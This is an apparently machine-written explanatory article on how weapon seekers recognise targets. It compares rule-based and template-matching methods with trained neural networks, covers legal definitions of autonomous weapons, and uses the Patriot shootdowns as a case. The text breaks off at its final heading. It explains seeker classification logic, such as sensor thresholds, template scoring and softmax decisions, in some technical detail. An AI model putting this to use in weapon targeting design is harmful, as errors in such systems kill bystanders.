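# Deep-learning target recognition compared with rule-based and template-matching weapon seekers

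## What a weapon seeker does and what the dispute is about

A guided weapon is a missile, bomb, torpedo or drone that corrects its course after launch. Many carry a seeker, a sensor and processor that find or follow a target and steer the weapon to it. The sensor may pick up heat, visible light, sound, radar echoes or the transmissions of an enemy radar. The processor turns those readings into steering commands, and in some weapons it also works out what the readings show.

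For decades, engineers have built seekers that recognise targets. A rule-based seeker accepts a target when measured quantities, such as temperature or length, pass limits that engineers set in advance. Template matching scores a sensor reading by its similarity to stored signatures of known targets. Some newer seekers use a learned classifier, a neural network whose decision rule comes from training on labelled examples. People who study these weapons disagree about whether using a learned classifier creates a different kind of weapon or only a more accurate one.

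All of these methods have to work under tight limits. *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase*, a slide presentation from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (Gray, 2023), contrasts munitions with the targeting equipment on reusable platforms. A munition is expendable, so its sensors are cheap. It has little room, power or computing capacity, and only seconds to minutes to find its target. The reusable equipment has far better sensors and minutes or more to find a target. A recognition method that does well on a laboratory computer may therefore be unusable in a missile.

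### The steps of an engagement

Suppose a reconnaissance drone spots a column of tanks on a road and a unit fires a missile at the column. The first step is search. A person sets where and when it happens by choosing the aim point and launch time, and the seeker scans whatever is in front of it once it switches on. The second step is detection, which means picking out part of the reading that stands out from the clutter (everything in the reading that is not the target, such as ground, trees and buildings). The processor usually does this, though a person watching a video link can too.

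Target classification is deciding what kind of object a sensor reading shows, such as a tank, a truck or a bus. Target selection is deciding which particular object the weapon attacks. A seeker that has correctly classified four tanks must still select one to dive at, and a person who sees the same four tanks on a screen may choose to attack none. Either a person or the weapon can carry out each step.

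After target selection, the seeker tracks the target by following one image region or signal from frame to frame. The processor can do this without identifying the object. The last step is impact, when terminal guidance steers the weapon through the final part of its flight. This step is almost entirely automatic, although an operator with a working radio link can sometimes call off the attack.

### Three tasks that people confuse

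Weapons called "autonomous" do very different amounts of this work. The least demanding task is flying to a place. A person locates the target and supplies coordinates, and the weapon goes there and explodes, whatever is there when it arrives. In a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that works for public scrutiny of weapons, Richard Moyes describes this as applying force to a "where and when". Shells and ordinary aircraft bombs work this way and need no model of what they hit.

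A seeker must do more to follow an object that a person picked. The operator marks a vehicle on a screen, and the seeker tracks it until impact. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that can wait in the air for a target and then dive on it). Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but operators still did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive.

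The remaining task is to pick an object of a given class. The person supplies a description and an area, and the weapon finds something there that fits. Article 36 calls this applying force to a "what". The Israeli Harpy drone could already find and attack enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security. The Russian V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without an operator.

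| Step | Flying to a place | Following an object a person picked | Picking an object of a given class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person, before launch | Person, usually by video | Person sets the area, weapon scans it |
| Detection | Person, before launch | Person, sometimes with software prompts | Weapon |
| Classification | Person, before launch | Person | Weapon |
| Selection | Person | Person | Weapon |
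| Tracking | Not needed | Weapon | Weapon |
| Impact | Weapon | Weapon, sometimes with a human abort | Weapon, sometimes with a human abort |

The same hardware can perform more than one of these tasks, so inspecting the seeker will not always reveal which one the weapon performs in the field. The Altius, a drone made by the American defence company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023, according to Just Security, that an operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort.

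### Target profiles and the two ways to be wrong

A weapon that picks its own target needs a target profile, the set of sensor readings that will cause it to attack. Article 36's simplest example is the landmine. An anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight above 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150 kg. The designer of the anti-personnel mine intended it for enemy soldiers, but its profile contains only a weight, so a child or a cow will also set it off without any malfunction. Every target profile is similarly an approximation of what somebody intended.

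If a heat sensor that accepts hot vehicle engines replaces the pressure plate, and the commander wants to destroy armoured vehicles, the seeker can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm when it accepts something the commander did not want to attack, perhaps a sun-warmed rock or a civilian bus. It misses a target when it passes over a tank whose engine has been off since morning. Engineers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If they require a certain outline as well as heat, the bus may no longer match the profile, but a tank half hidden behind a wall may not match it either. Article 36 concludes that cruder profiles call for stricter control over where the weapon is used.

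What a weapon will do depends on its surroundings as well as its error rates. A hypothetical seeker might correctly accept 95% of tanks and wrongly accept 2% of other warm objects. In an area with 10 tanks and 1,000 other warm objects, it would accept nine or ten tanks and 20 other objects on average, so about two in three of its acceptances would be false alarms. In empty country with 10 tanks and only 50 other warm objects, the same seeker would produce one false alarm on average. Article 36 similarly argues that, for weapons that strike once, the chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles share the area.

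### What makes a weapon autonomous

The main definitions of an autonomous weapon are based on what it does without a person, regardless of the technology it uses. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, a match between sensor readings and a generalised target profile triggers the attack. Such a weapon "may, but need not, rely on artificial intelligence". The ICRC includes mines, certain loitering munitions and the close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles, at least in some of their modes. It excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigating or in locking on to a target defined beforehand.

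The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, uses much the same core definition as the ICRC. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition does not mention AI, though the directive sets additional requirements for systems that use it. The most obvious difference from the ICRC is that the directive does not apply to mines.

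The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapon systems, which are meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, so the seeker must find the target by itself. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if the users' tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Gray puts much of the target acquisition done by munitions in this category. Under this functional approach, the same seeker running the same computation could belong to an autonomous weapon if a crew fired it into an area where they had selected no targets.

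It is unclear how much a human operator's selection of a target group covers. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm launched at a formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is hard to say whether they are attacking the group the operator selected or anything that looks like a tank.

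International drafts also define weapons by what they do. A group of government experts has worked on a shared description under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. Its December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, including weapons whose target parameters were set by a person. Nigeria's delegation, in a United Nations transcript, welcomed the proposed wording as "technologically neutral". All these texts rely mainly on the concept of selection, and the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* finds it striking how little attention its meaning has received.

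None of this wording is final. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recounts that a US presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. No new text appears to have come out by early December. In Geneva, the treaty's review conference ended in November without opening treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that states settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of undecided legal status.

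### The two claims

One claim is that learned recognition makes a seeker a different kind of weapon. An officer can describe the target profile of a mine or an engine-heat seeker in a sentence, then use a map to consider what else in the area would match it. Article 36 argues that machine learning may take this ability away, because people may be unable to find out which features of an object trigger recognition, and the objects that trigger it falsely may look nothing like the target to a person. The ICRC goes further in its published questions and answers on military AI, where it holds that if AI makes a weapon's functioning opaque, the user cannot control its effects. The weapon is therefore indiscriminate by nature, in the ICRC's view, which would make it unlawful.

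Supporters of this claim can also point to how armed forces use the older systems. According to the ICRC, today's autonomous weapons mostly attack missiles, radars and warships, most are used only where civilians are absent or kept out, and air defences generally run on simple rules. The ICRC sees military interest moving towards more types of target and more situations. If learned classifiers make it practical to look for trucks in a town, then changing the software also changes where the weapon is used.

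The opposing claim is that a learned classifier does the same job as a template matcher, but more accurately. It receives the same kind of sensor reading at the same step of the engagement and returns the same kind of answer, and the functional definitions treat the two alike. Older weapons also have profiles that match the commander's intention imperfectly, and a pressure plate is one of the crudest. If a network mistakes fewer buses for tanks, the strikes come closer to what the commander intended and fewer bystanders die. The network's decision rule is also normally fixed before use, so the weapon does not change its own profile in flight. Article 36 treats weapons that would do so as a separate problem and proposes to prohibit them.

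The two sides disagree about whether a commander can know in advance what sort of thing will set the weapon off by mistake, and whether that knowledge matters if tests have shown such mistakes to be rare. They could accept the same accuracy figure and still disagree about both questions.

The argument is easily confused because a seeker's method and its task often change together. A drone that gains a neural network may also start choosing its own targets instead of following an operator's choice, and people may then credit or blame the network for both changes. Either change can happen without the other. The Harpy picked its own targets long before deep learning was practical, and a designer can use a neural network only to track a vehicle that a person has marked. A fair test of the two claims holds the task constant and changes only the method.

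### What each kind of evidence can show

Documented weapons show which methods real seekers have used and for which tasks. The record comes largely from manufacturers, and Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Benchmarks, in which different methods classify the same images, give the most direct comparison of accuracy, though only for those images. Gray questions whether a difference as small as 89.7% against 89.5% is statistically significant. He also calls it a significant problem that classifiers trained on computer-generated images do worse on real sensor data.

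Controlled experiments can show why a classifier got its score. The experimenter changes the background or the viewing angle and holds everything else constant, so a fall in accuracy points to the cue the classifier was relying on. Researchers also look for the worst case by attacking classifiers, for example with printed patterns computed to cause errors. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often an enemy could cause that failure through smoke and mud.

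Drone use in the Russia-Ukraine war provides evidence from real combat, with jamming and an enemy who adapts. However, many accounts come from the two armies and their suppliers, and a video of a hit does not show how many attempts failed. A military's test practice shows what it demands before fielding a weapon, and therefore whether it treats learned classifiers as a special case. For example, Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that the autonomy algorithms of AI systems can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data.

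Measurements cannot settle which differences between seekers should count as differences of kind. That question calls for legal and conceptual argument, which still depends on the other evidence for its facts. For example, whether a commander can foresee a learned classifier's mistakes is partly an empirical question, so an argument based on the classifier's opacity is only as strong as the experiments that support it.

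## How rule-based and template-matching seekers choose a target

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI traces the technology that lets weapons find their own targets to the 1970s. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes two common approaches. An algorithm can search for anomalies, such as a bright spot or a strong contrast, or it can compare the sensor reading with existing data about the target. Rule-based seekers mostly search for anomalies, while template-matching seekers compare readings with stored data. A seeker can also do both, using a rule that needs little computation to find candidates and stored signatures to classify them.

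### Rules in an anti-tank munition

The CBU-105 is an American bomb for attacking groups of armoured vehicles. According to the weapons specialist Jenzen-Jones, the bomb opens in the air and ejects ten cylinders, which descend on parachutes. At a set height, each cylinder drops its parachute, and a rocket motor spins the cylinder and lifts it again. The cylinder then throws out four discs called Skeets. As a Skeet spins and falls, its infrared sensor and laser sweep the ground below. If the readings meet the targeting parameters, an explosive charge turns the disc's copper plate into a slug and drives it down into the vehicle. A Skeet cannot steer, so it is a seeker only in a loose sense, but it classifies and selects targets without human involvement.

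The infrared sensor detects heat and the laser detects a vehicle's shape, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A simplified rule might be to fire only if a spot is hotter than its surroundings by a set amount and the laser shows an object of at least a set height. An engineer can read, question or change either condition.

Engineers can improve such a rule by adding another sensor. The first version of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon had only an infrared sensor. The Air Force added an active sensor to improve performance against cooler targets and countermeasures, according to *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, a fiscal year 1998 report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office.

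SMArt 155, a German artillery shell with a similar submunition, also combines sensors. According to Defense Update, it calculates an aim point only after both its infrared and its millimetre-wave sensors (which work at very short radio wavelengths) have indicated a target. *Target recognition for autonomous smart munitions* (Cohen, 1990) explains that sensors are paired this way because few natural objects cause false alarms in both infrared and radar. If each sensor wrongly accepts 2% of rocks and bushes, and the errors are independent, the two together wrongly accept only 0.04%, or one object in 2,500. Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more targets, because two sensors that each accept 95% of tanks will jointly accept only about 90%.

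That calculation does not apply to civilian vehicles. A bus has a hot engine and a large metal body, so if it triggers a false detection in one sensor, it may well do so in the other. A second rule helps most when the two rules make different errors.

### Rules for radar signals

Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radar transmitters, detects its target's radio signals and needs no picture of it. Its manufacturer, IAI (2025), describes it as a "fully autonomous" weapon whose seeker covers a wide range of radio frequencies. Radar-hunting seekers in general can measure a signal's frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. Engineers can store limits on these quantities for each known radar in a library, and the seeker accepts a signal that falls within the limits of an entry.

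IAI's brochure does not describe how Harpy makes this comparison. Palladyne AI, which markets the drone, states only that the seeker can "locate and identify frequencies". The library is therefore a plausible but undocumented explanation of Harpy's logic.

A profile made of radio measurements contains nothing about who owns the transmitter or who is standing beside it, so a civilian radar with similar enough signals would match. The profile also would not match an air-defence radar that is switched off. Kayser and Pletsch point out that some crews switch their radars off to avoid detection, and that an autonomous weapon can attack when the radar comes back on. The smaller Mini Harpy adds a camera, and they report that a person watching its video currently approves each attack.

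### Scoring a reading against a template

To match a template, the processor lays the stored signature over part of the new reading and calculates a score. A standard measure is normalised correlation. If the template's pixel values are t₁, t₂ and so on, and the new reading's values are x₁, x₂ and so on, the score is:

score = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / √[Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here t̄ and x̄ are the averages of the two sets of values, and Σ means the sum over all pixels. The formula subtracts each set's average from its values, multiplies the results pixel by pixel, adds the products and divides by a number that keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the two patterns rise and fall together exactly.

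A template of four pixels, (1, 3, 5, 3), has an average of 3, and subtracting the average leaves (−2, 0, 2, 0). A brighter reading, (11, 13, 15, 13), has an average of 13 and also leaves (−2, 0, 2, 0). Multiplying the two sets pixel by pixel and adding the products gives 4 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8. The squares in each set also add up to 8, so the score is 8 / √(8 × 8) = 1, the same as it would be without the extra brightness.

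If the pattern shifts one pixel to the right, with the last value wrapping around to the front, the reading becomes (3, 1, 3, 5), or (0, −2, 0, 2) after subtraction. Every product is then zero, so the score is 0 even though the same target is still there.

| Reading | What has changed | Score against (1, 3, 5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 13, 15, 13) | Brighter everywhere | 1 |
| (2, 3, 4, 3) | Same pattern, half the contrast | 1 |
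| (3, 1, 3, 5) | Shifted by one pixel | 0 |
| (1, 3, 3, 3) | Brightest pixel hidden | 0.82 |

The pattern with half the contrast scores as highly as the original, so a designer may want a separate rule for minimum signal strength. A seeker that requires a score of 0.9 would miss the partly hidden target. Lowering the limit to 0.8 would let the seeker accept it, but also more of the other objects that look similar.

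A small shift can ruin the match score, so the processor must slide the template across the reading and keep the best score. It also needs many templates, because a tank looks different from the front and from the side. *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning* (Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps for radar images of vehicles. The software estimates which way the vehicle points, keeps only the brightest pixels, and correlates them with the templates near that angle. It then reports the vehicle type of the template that correlates best.

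One system, a network built from templates, starts with one template for every 5 degrees of rotation. That makes 72 templates per vehicle type, or 720 for ten types. Trying all of them at 1,000 positions would mean computing 720,000 scores for a single image. Estimating the vehicle's angle first reduces that number and removes some chances for a false match.

### Brimstone and anti-ship missiles

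Brimstone is a British anti-armour missile with a radar seeker that is still in use. Think Defence reports that on October 19, 2026 the Ministry of Defence said clearances were in place for Brimstone 3 on the Protector drone. The pilot can select a target directly or launch the missile at targets that are out of sight, in which case the missile searches an area for vehicles by itself. Its radar works at 94 GHz and, according to CSIS, produces high-resolution images for target recognition algorithms to evaluate.

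*Brimstone*, a Royal Air Force briefing (Mulholland, 2006), lists armoured personnel carriers, air-defence vehicles, self-propelled guns and main battle tanks among the missile's targets. As the missile flies, its radar sweeps the ground ahead and its processor detects and classifies objects. A seeker like this could use the matching steps described above, but neither Mulholland nor CSIS explains how Brimstone's algorithms compare a radar return with stored data.

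Mulholland describes a mode in which the crew fires three or six missiles at a column of vehicles, and each missile attacks a vehicle with a different number in the sequence. The seeker applies this counting rule after classification. If it mistook a bus near the head of the column for a tank, the bus would be at risk, and every vehicle behind it would get the wrong number.

Anti-ship missiles face a similar matching problem against a simpler background. *Signal Processing for Missile Guidance* (Boone and Steinberg, 1988) describes work at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory on missiles that must pick out a valuable ship among several. A planning system would supply the reference data for classification, so the same missile could carry different target profiles on different missions.

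The anti-ship radars of the time produced a range profile rather than a picture. A range profile shows how strongly the ship reflects at each distance from the missile, and it depends heavily on the viewing angle. If the radar divides distance into 5-metre steps, a ship 150 metres long and 20 metres wide fills 30 steps when seen from the bow but only four from the side. Boone and Steinberg report that conventional classifiers do substantially worse from the side. A classifier that works over a wider range of angles needs fewer stored examples, which matters when the missile has little memory.

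An infrared seeker that forms an image can use the ship's outline, but its design involves a trade-off between detection range and detail. Larger pixels collect more of the ship's heat, so the seeker can detect it from farther away, but they lose detail needed for classification. Boone and Steinberg started with small pixels and applied a bank of filters, each tuned to objects of a certain size and shape. In simulations, this method detected ship silhouettes about as well as human observers watching a screen.

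### Limits on area and time

Older weapons often restrict where and for how long a seeker can search. A Skeet is designed to destroy itself if it has found no target 8 seconds after release, or by the time it is about 15 metres above the ground. Jenzen-Jones adds that a battery time-out is meant to disable any Skeet that reaches the ground intact. According to GD-OTS, SMArt 155 has two separate self-destruct mechanisms.

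Before launching Brimstone, the crew enters the target position and the distances along the flight path at which the missile should start searching, stop searching and destroy itself. Army Technology describes the starting point as a way to reduce collateral damage, since the missile can fly past nearer vehicles before it begins to search.

These limits reduce the harm that a poor target profile can do. A warm bus may match a Skeet's profile, but the Skeet endangers only buses beneath it during its 8-second search. Harpy is less restricted, and IAI advertises its long range and extended loitering time. None of these limits depends on how the seeker recognises targets, so a designer could apply them to a weapon with a neural network too. A commander who lengthened the search because a network seemed more accurate would give up a separate safeguard.

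### What engineers set and what comes from data

Even a simple rule usually contains numbers that come from measurements. One common rule for finding candidates in a radar image compares the average signal power in a small window with the average in a ring around it. If the window averages 10 and the ring averages 2, the ratio is 5, so a threshold of 4 would accept the window as a possible target. Engineers choose the size of the window and ring and decide how many false alarms they can tolerate. In the version Masarik and colleagues use, the threshold is then calculated from a statistical model of clutter, with one quantity estimated from recorded backgrounds.

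An engineer can explain the rule's faults. If a second vehicle stands in the ring and raises its average to 4, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the rule rejects the same target. Masarik and colleagues handle this by running the detector again with the earlier detections masked out. In their example image of an open field with four vehicles, the detector also marked five places in a group of trees. The rule worked as intended, because those places did stand out from their surroundings, even though they were not vehicles.

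Cohen describes a similar mixture in smart munitions. Engineers choose what to measure, such as length or heat, then either set the thresholds themselves by analysing real or simulated target data or feed the data to an algorithm that adjusts them. He calls both procedures "training". He also acknowledges that any library of signatures is small compared with what a munition may encounter in the field, so he recommends an earlier stage that rejects objects too unlike any target of interest, such as cars, buses and farm tractors.

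The line between these methods and learned classifiers is therefore not sharp. Boone and Steinberg's 1988 diagram of an anti-ship seeker already listed neural networks as one option for the classifier, alongside a method that picks the nearest stored example. They tested small networks on ship profiles and found the results promising in some cases, but too preliminary for firm conclusions.

Masarik and colleagues build a neural network whose starting values are stored templates, so that before training it "literally performs conventional template matching". Training then changes the templates and lets the score for one vehicle type affect the decision about another. After training, the templates still resembled radar images of the vehicles. But a person can explain gradually less of the final decision as the network moves away from plain template matching. With plain template matching, an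 investigator can pull up the stored image that matched best, but once training has adjusted the templates and mixed their scores, that image accounts for only part of the result.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The official inquiries describe in unusual detail how hand-set rules can go wrong, although Patriot is not a seeker that picks its own targets in the sense used so far. The rules that failed ran on a computer on the ground, and human crews took part in the decisions to fire.

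On March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defence.

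The computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic identification signal. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the quantities the computer analysed. Engineers had set the criteria to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them very broad. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and fitted to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

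Several other things also had to go wrong. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The missile battery could have used a second type of identification code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air picture. They had also trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

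*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the missile crew had followed procedures. This can be true even if the broad criteria were also at fault, because a working transponder would have saved the Tornado, but the aircraft needed one because the criteria were so broad.

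On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. More people were involved than in the Tornado case, but if they all relied on the same kind of computer classification, their agreement provided little independent confirmation.

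The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined both incidents and found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries instead faced nine enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 allied flights. With so few missiles among so many flights, even an error rate of about one in 20,000 flights, which would look excellent in most tests, meant two shootdowns and three deaths. The board recommended giving operators more control.

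The shootdowns suggest that simple rules make a weapon's errors easier to diagnose but do not ensure that anyone will foresee them. Engineers could have read the Patriot criteria before the war and asked which friendly aircraft would meet them, but apparently nobody did so in time to protect the Tornado. After the accident, investigators could name the faulty criteria and propose a specific correction.

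### Failures and numbers that remain hidden

Other known failures have little to do with recognition. DOT&E reported that some bombs of the CBU-105 family opened too early at high altitude, probably because of a faulty fuze. The munitions archive OSMP holds a 2015 photograph of a spent cylinder with two of its four Skeets still attached, and quotes Human Rights Watch as saying that CBU-105s wounded at least two civilians. The injuries alone do not show whether a Skeet targeted the wrong object. Jenzen-Jones notes that the warhead also throws out smaller projectiles, which can hit people near a correctly chosen vehicle.

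An outsider can learn from published descriptions what sort of object each of these weapons attacks, but not whether a particular bus would qualify as a target. The descriptions omit the heat limits in a Skeet, the signal limits in Harpy and the score that Brimstone requires before it attacks. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. Mulholland reports that 21 of the 22 Brimstones fired in the Royal Air Force's 2005 trials hit, but gives no false-alarm rate and does not mention whether there were any civilian vehicles on the range.

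## How a trained neural network chooses a target

To build a learned classifier, developers collect images, label each one with the correct answer, and let a computer adjust the network's weights, a long list of numbers, until its answers mostly match the labels. Developers normally freeze the weights before the weapon enters service, and the seeker then applies them to whatever its sensor picks up.

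Some older designs use a neural network only for the final classification step. *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* (Westlake, 2021), a doctoral thesis with funding from the missile maker MBDA, describes one such design for recognising ships. Its software separates a ship's bright outline from the sea, divides it into six parts and calculates six shape measurements for each. Neural networks then use these 36 numbers to classify the ship by type. Engineers chose the measurements and training determines only how much each one counts, whereas in deep learning training also determines what to measure.

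### Layers of learned filters

The simplest learned classifier has a single layer. To get a score for "tank", it multiplies each pixel value by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. It does the same for "truck" with a different set of weights. Stanford University's course notes, *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), interpret each set of weights as a template, because multiplying and adding pixel by pixel is almost what a template matcher does. Training derives this template from all the examples together, so it need not look like any particular tank. A negative weight makes a bright pixel count against a class.

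The Stanford notes give the example of a "ship" score that rises when the sides of the picture contain a lot of blue, which is probably water. Training strengthens any cue that tends to appear with the right label, whether or not the cue is part of the object.

One template per class works poorly for a vehicle that can face any direction. A convolutional neural network, the usual design for images, uses many small filters instead. Each filter is a grid of weights that slides across the image, multiplying and adding at every position. Westlake notes that this operation is cross-correlation, which is also the basis of template matching.

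A filter with the weights (−1, 0, 1), for example, responds where an image gets brighter from left to right. If it slides along a row of pixels with values (2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8), its outputs are 0, 6, 6 and 0. The sixes mark the edge between the dark and bright halves. The outputs of one filter over the whole image form a map of where its pattern appears.

The network then applies a simple function to each map, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A second layer of filters slides over the results and can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners or curves. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, and the last layer turns those patterns into one score for each class. Engineers don't assign filters to features such as wheels or gun barrels, and many trained filters respond to patterns that have no name.

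### Turning scores into a decision

The scores can be any numbers, so most classifiers convert them into percentages with a formula known as softmax:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score for class i, e is about 2.718, and Σ means the sum over all classes. Suppose an image scores 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. The three powers of e add up to 64.7, and each class receives its own power's share of that total.

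| Class | Score | e to the power of the score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 54.6 | 84% |
| Truck | 2 | 7.4 | 11% |
| Bus | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. A seeker would accept this object as a tank if its threshold were 80%, but not if it were 90%. Engineers set this threshold by hand, as they do the minimum score for a template match.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 also give 84%, 11% and 4%, even though such low scores might mean that the image offers little evidence for any class. Image classification assumes "a given set of possible labels" (Stanford lecture slides, *Image Classification*, 2025). If the image shows a combine harvester, the formula still divides 100% among tank, truck and bus, so 84% does not necessarily mean an 84% chance of being right.

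### How training sets the weights

During training, the computer passes a labelled image through the network and calculates a loss, a number that is larger when the answer is worse. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. If the image in the example shows a tank, the loss is −ln(0.84), or about 0.17. If it shows a truck, the correct label received only 11% and the loss is about 2.17.

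The next step is backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The computer then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate sets the size of the step. If the image shows a truck and training could change the scores directly, one step with a learning rate of 1 would move them from 4, 2 and 1 to about 3.16, 2.89 and 0.96. The truck's share would rise from 11% to 41%, and the tank's would fall from 84% to 53%. Real training takes much smaller steps, changes weights instead of scores, and averages over a batch of images each time. In one set of runs, Westlake used 20 rounds of 1,000 batches of 32 images, or about 20,000 adjustments.

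This loss does not depend on which wrong answer the network favoured. If the image shows a bus and the correct label gets 60%, the loss is the same whether the other 40% went to "truck" or to "tank". For a weapon, those mistakes could have very different consequences. Developers who want training to reflect this must change the loss, for example by making it larger when a bus receives a high tank score.

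### What an object detector adds

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, but a seeker's view may contain several vehicles or none. An object detector also locates each object. It divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, predicts a few rectangular boxes that might enclose an object. A grid of 32 by 16 cells with three boxes per cell has 1,536 candidate boxes.

Westlake adapted YOLOv3, a widely used detector, to find warships. The software produces 19 numbers for every candidate box. Four give the box's position and size, and one, the objectness score, is an estimate of whether the box contains a ship at all. Another four are scores for broad types of ship, and the other ten are scores for particular designs. The software discards every box with an objectness score below 0.5, so unlike a bare softmax classifier, it can report that no ship is in view.

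The network often draws several boxes around the same ship. To remove the duplicates, the software keeps the box with the highest objectness score and deletes any other box that overlaps it too much. It measures overlap by dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area that they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their overlap is 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring box. Training does not change this rule, which could delete a real target if one tank stands partly behind another.

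If several targets remain on the list, the weapon must select one. Westlake treats prioritisation, or ranking targets by their military value, as a separate task. A designer could write it as an ordinary rule, such as "attack the air-defence vehicle first" or "attack the object nearest the centre of the view". The neural network would then detect and classify objects, and the hand-written rule would select the target.

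### The same tank from a new angle, half hidden by trees

Suppose a tank stands at the edge of a wood with branches covering its tracks and half its hull. The missile dives steeply, and nobody has recorded this type of tank from such a high angle.

A template matcher compares the reading with the nearest views in its library. The match score drops because the steep angle shifts the tank's features from their positions in the templates, and leaves cover much of the tank. Clutter can also produce false matches. In lecture slides from the University of North Carolina, the result of correlating a picture of a chair with an image that contains the chair is described as "pretty much garbage". Engineers could lower the minimum score or add steep views to the library, and they can see beforehand that those views are missing.

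A neural network can add up evidence from the parts that remain visible. If the tank's score of 4 came from 2 points for the gun barrel, 1 for the turret and 1 for the tracks, hiding the tracks would lower it to 3. With truck and bus still scoring 2 and 1, the tank's share would fall from 84% to 67%. A seeker would still accept the tank if its threshold were 60%, but not if it were 80%. Real networks rarely divide an object so neatly, but this is roughly why they can tolerate some hidden pixels.

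The new angle is harder to reason about. If the training images showed other tanks from above, the filters may work on this one too. Being able to handle views that nobody stored is a main attraction of the method. Westlake also expects learned features to cope better than hand-made ones with clutter and bad weather. But if the training images contained no steep views, the network might give a high score to "tank" or an equally high score to "truck", and an engineer cannot tell which by looking at the weights. The branches might raise the tank score if the tanks in the training images often stood near trees.

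Developers can prepare a network for such conditions by altering the training images, which is called data augmentation. Westlake rotated ship images by up to 5 degrees, cropped and resized them, and added blur and sensor noise. For the tank, developers might paste branches over some of the vehicles while keeping the label "tank". The altered images are meant to teach the network to give the same answer despite these changes.

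The right alterations to training images depend on the sensor. In *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, Kreucher trained networks on images from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes gathered along a flight path into an image of the ground. He shifted the vehicles, added clutter and swapped some bright pixels with their neighbours. But he notes that developers cannot rotate radar images as freely as photographs. A vehicle's reflections depend strongly on the direction of the radar beam, so a rotated image may show something that no radar would record.

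### What developers specify and where the target profile is

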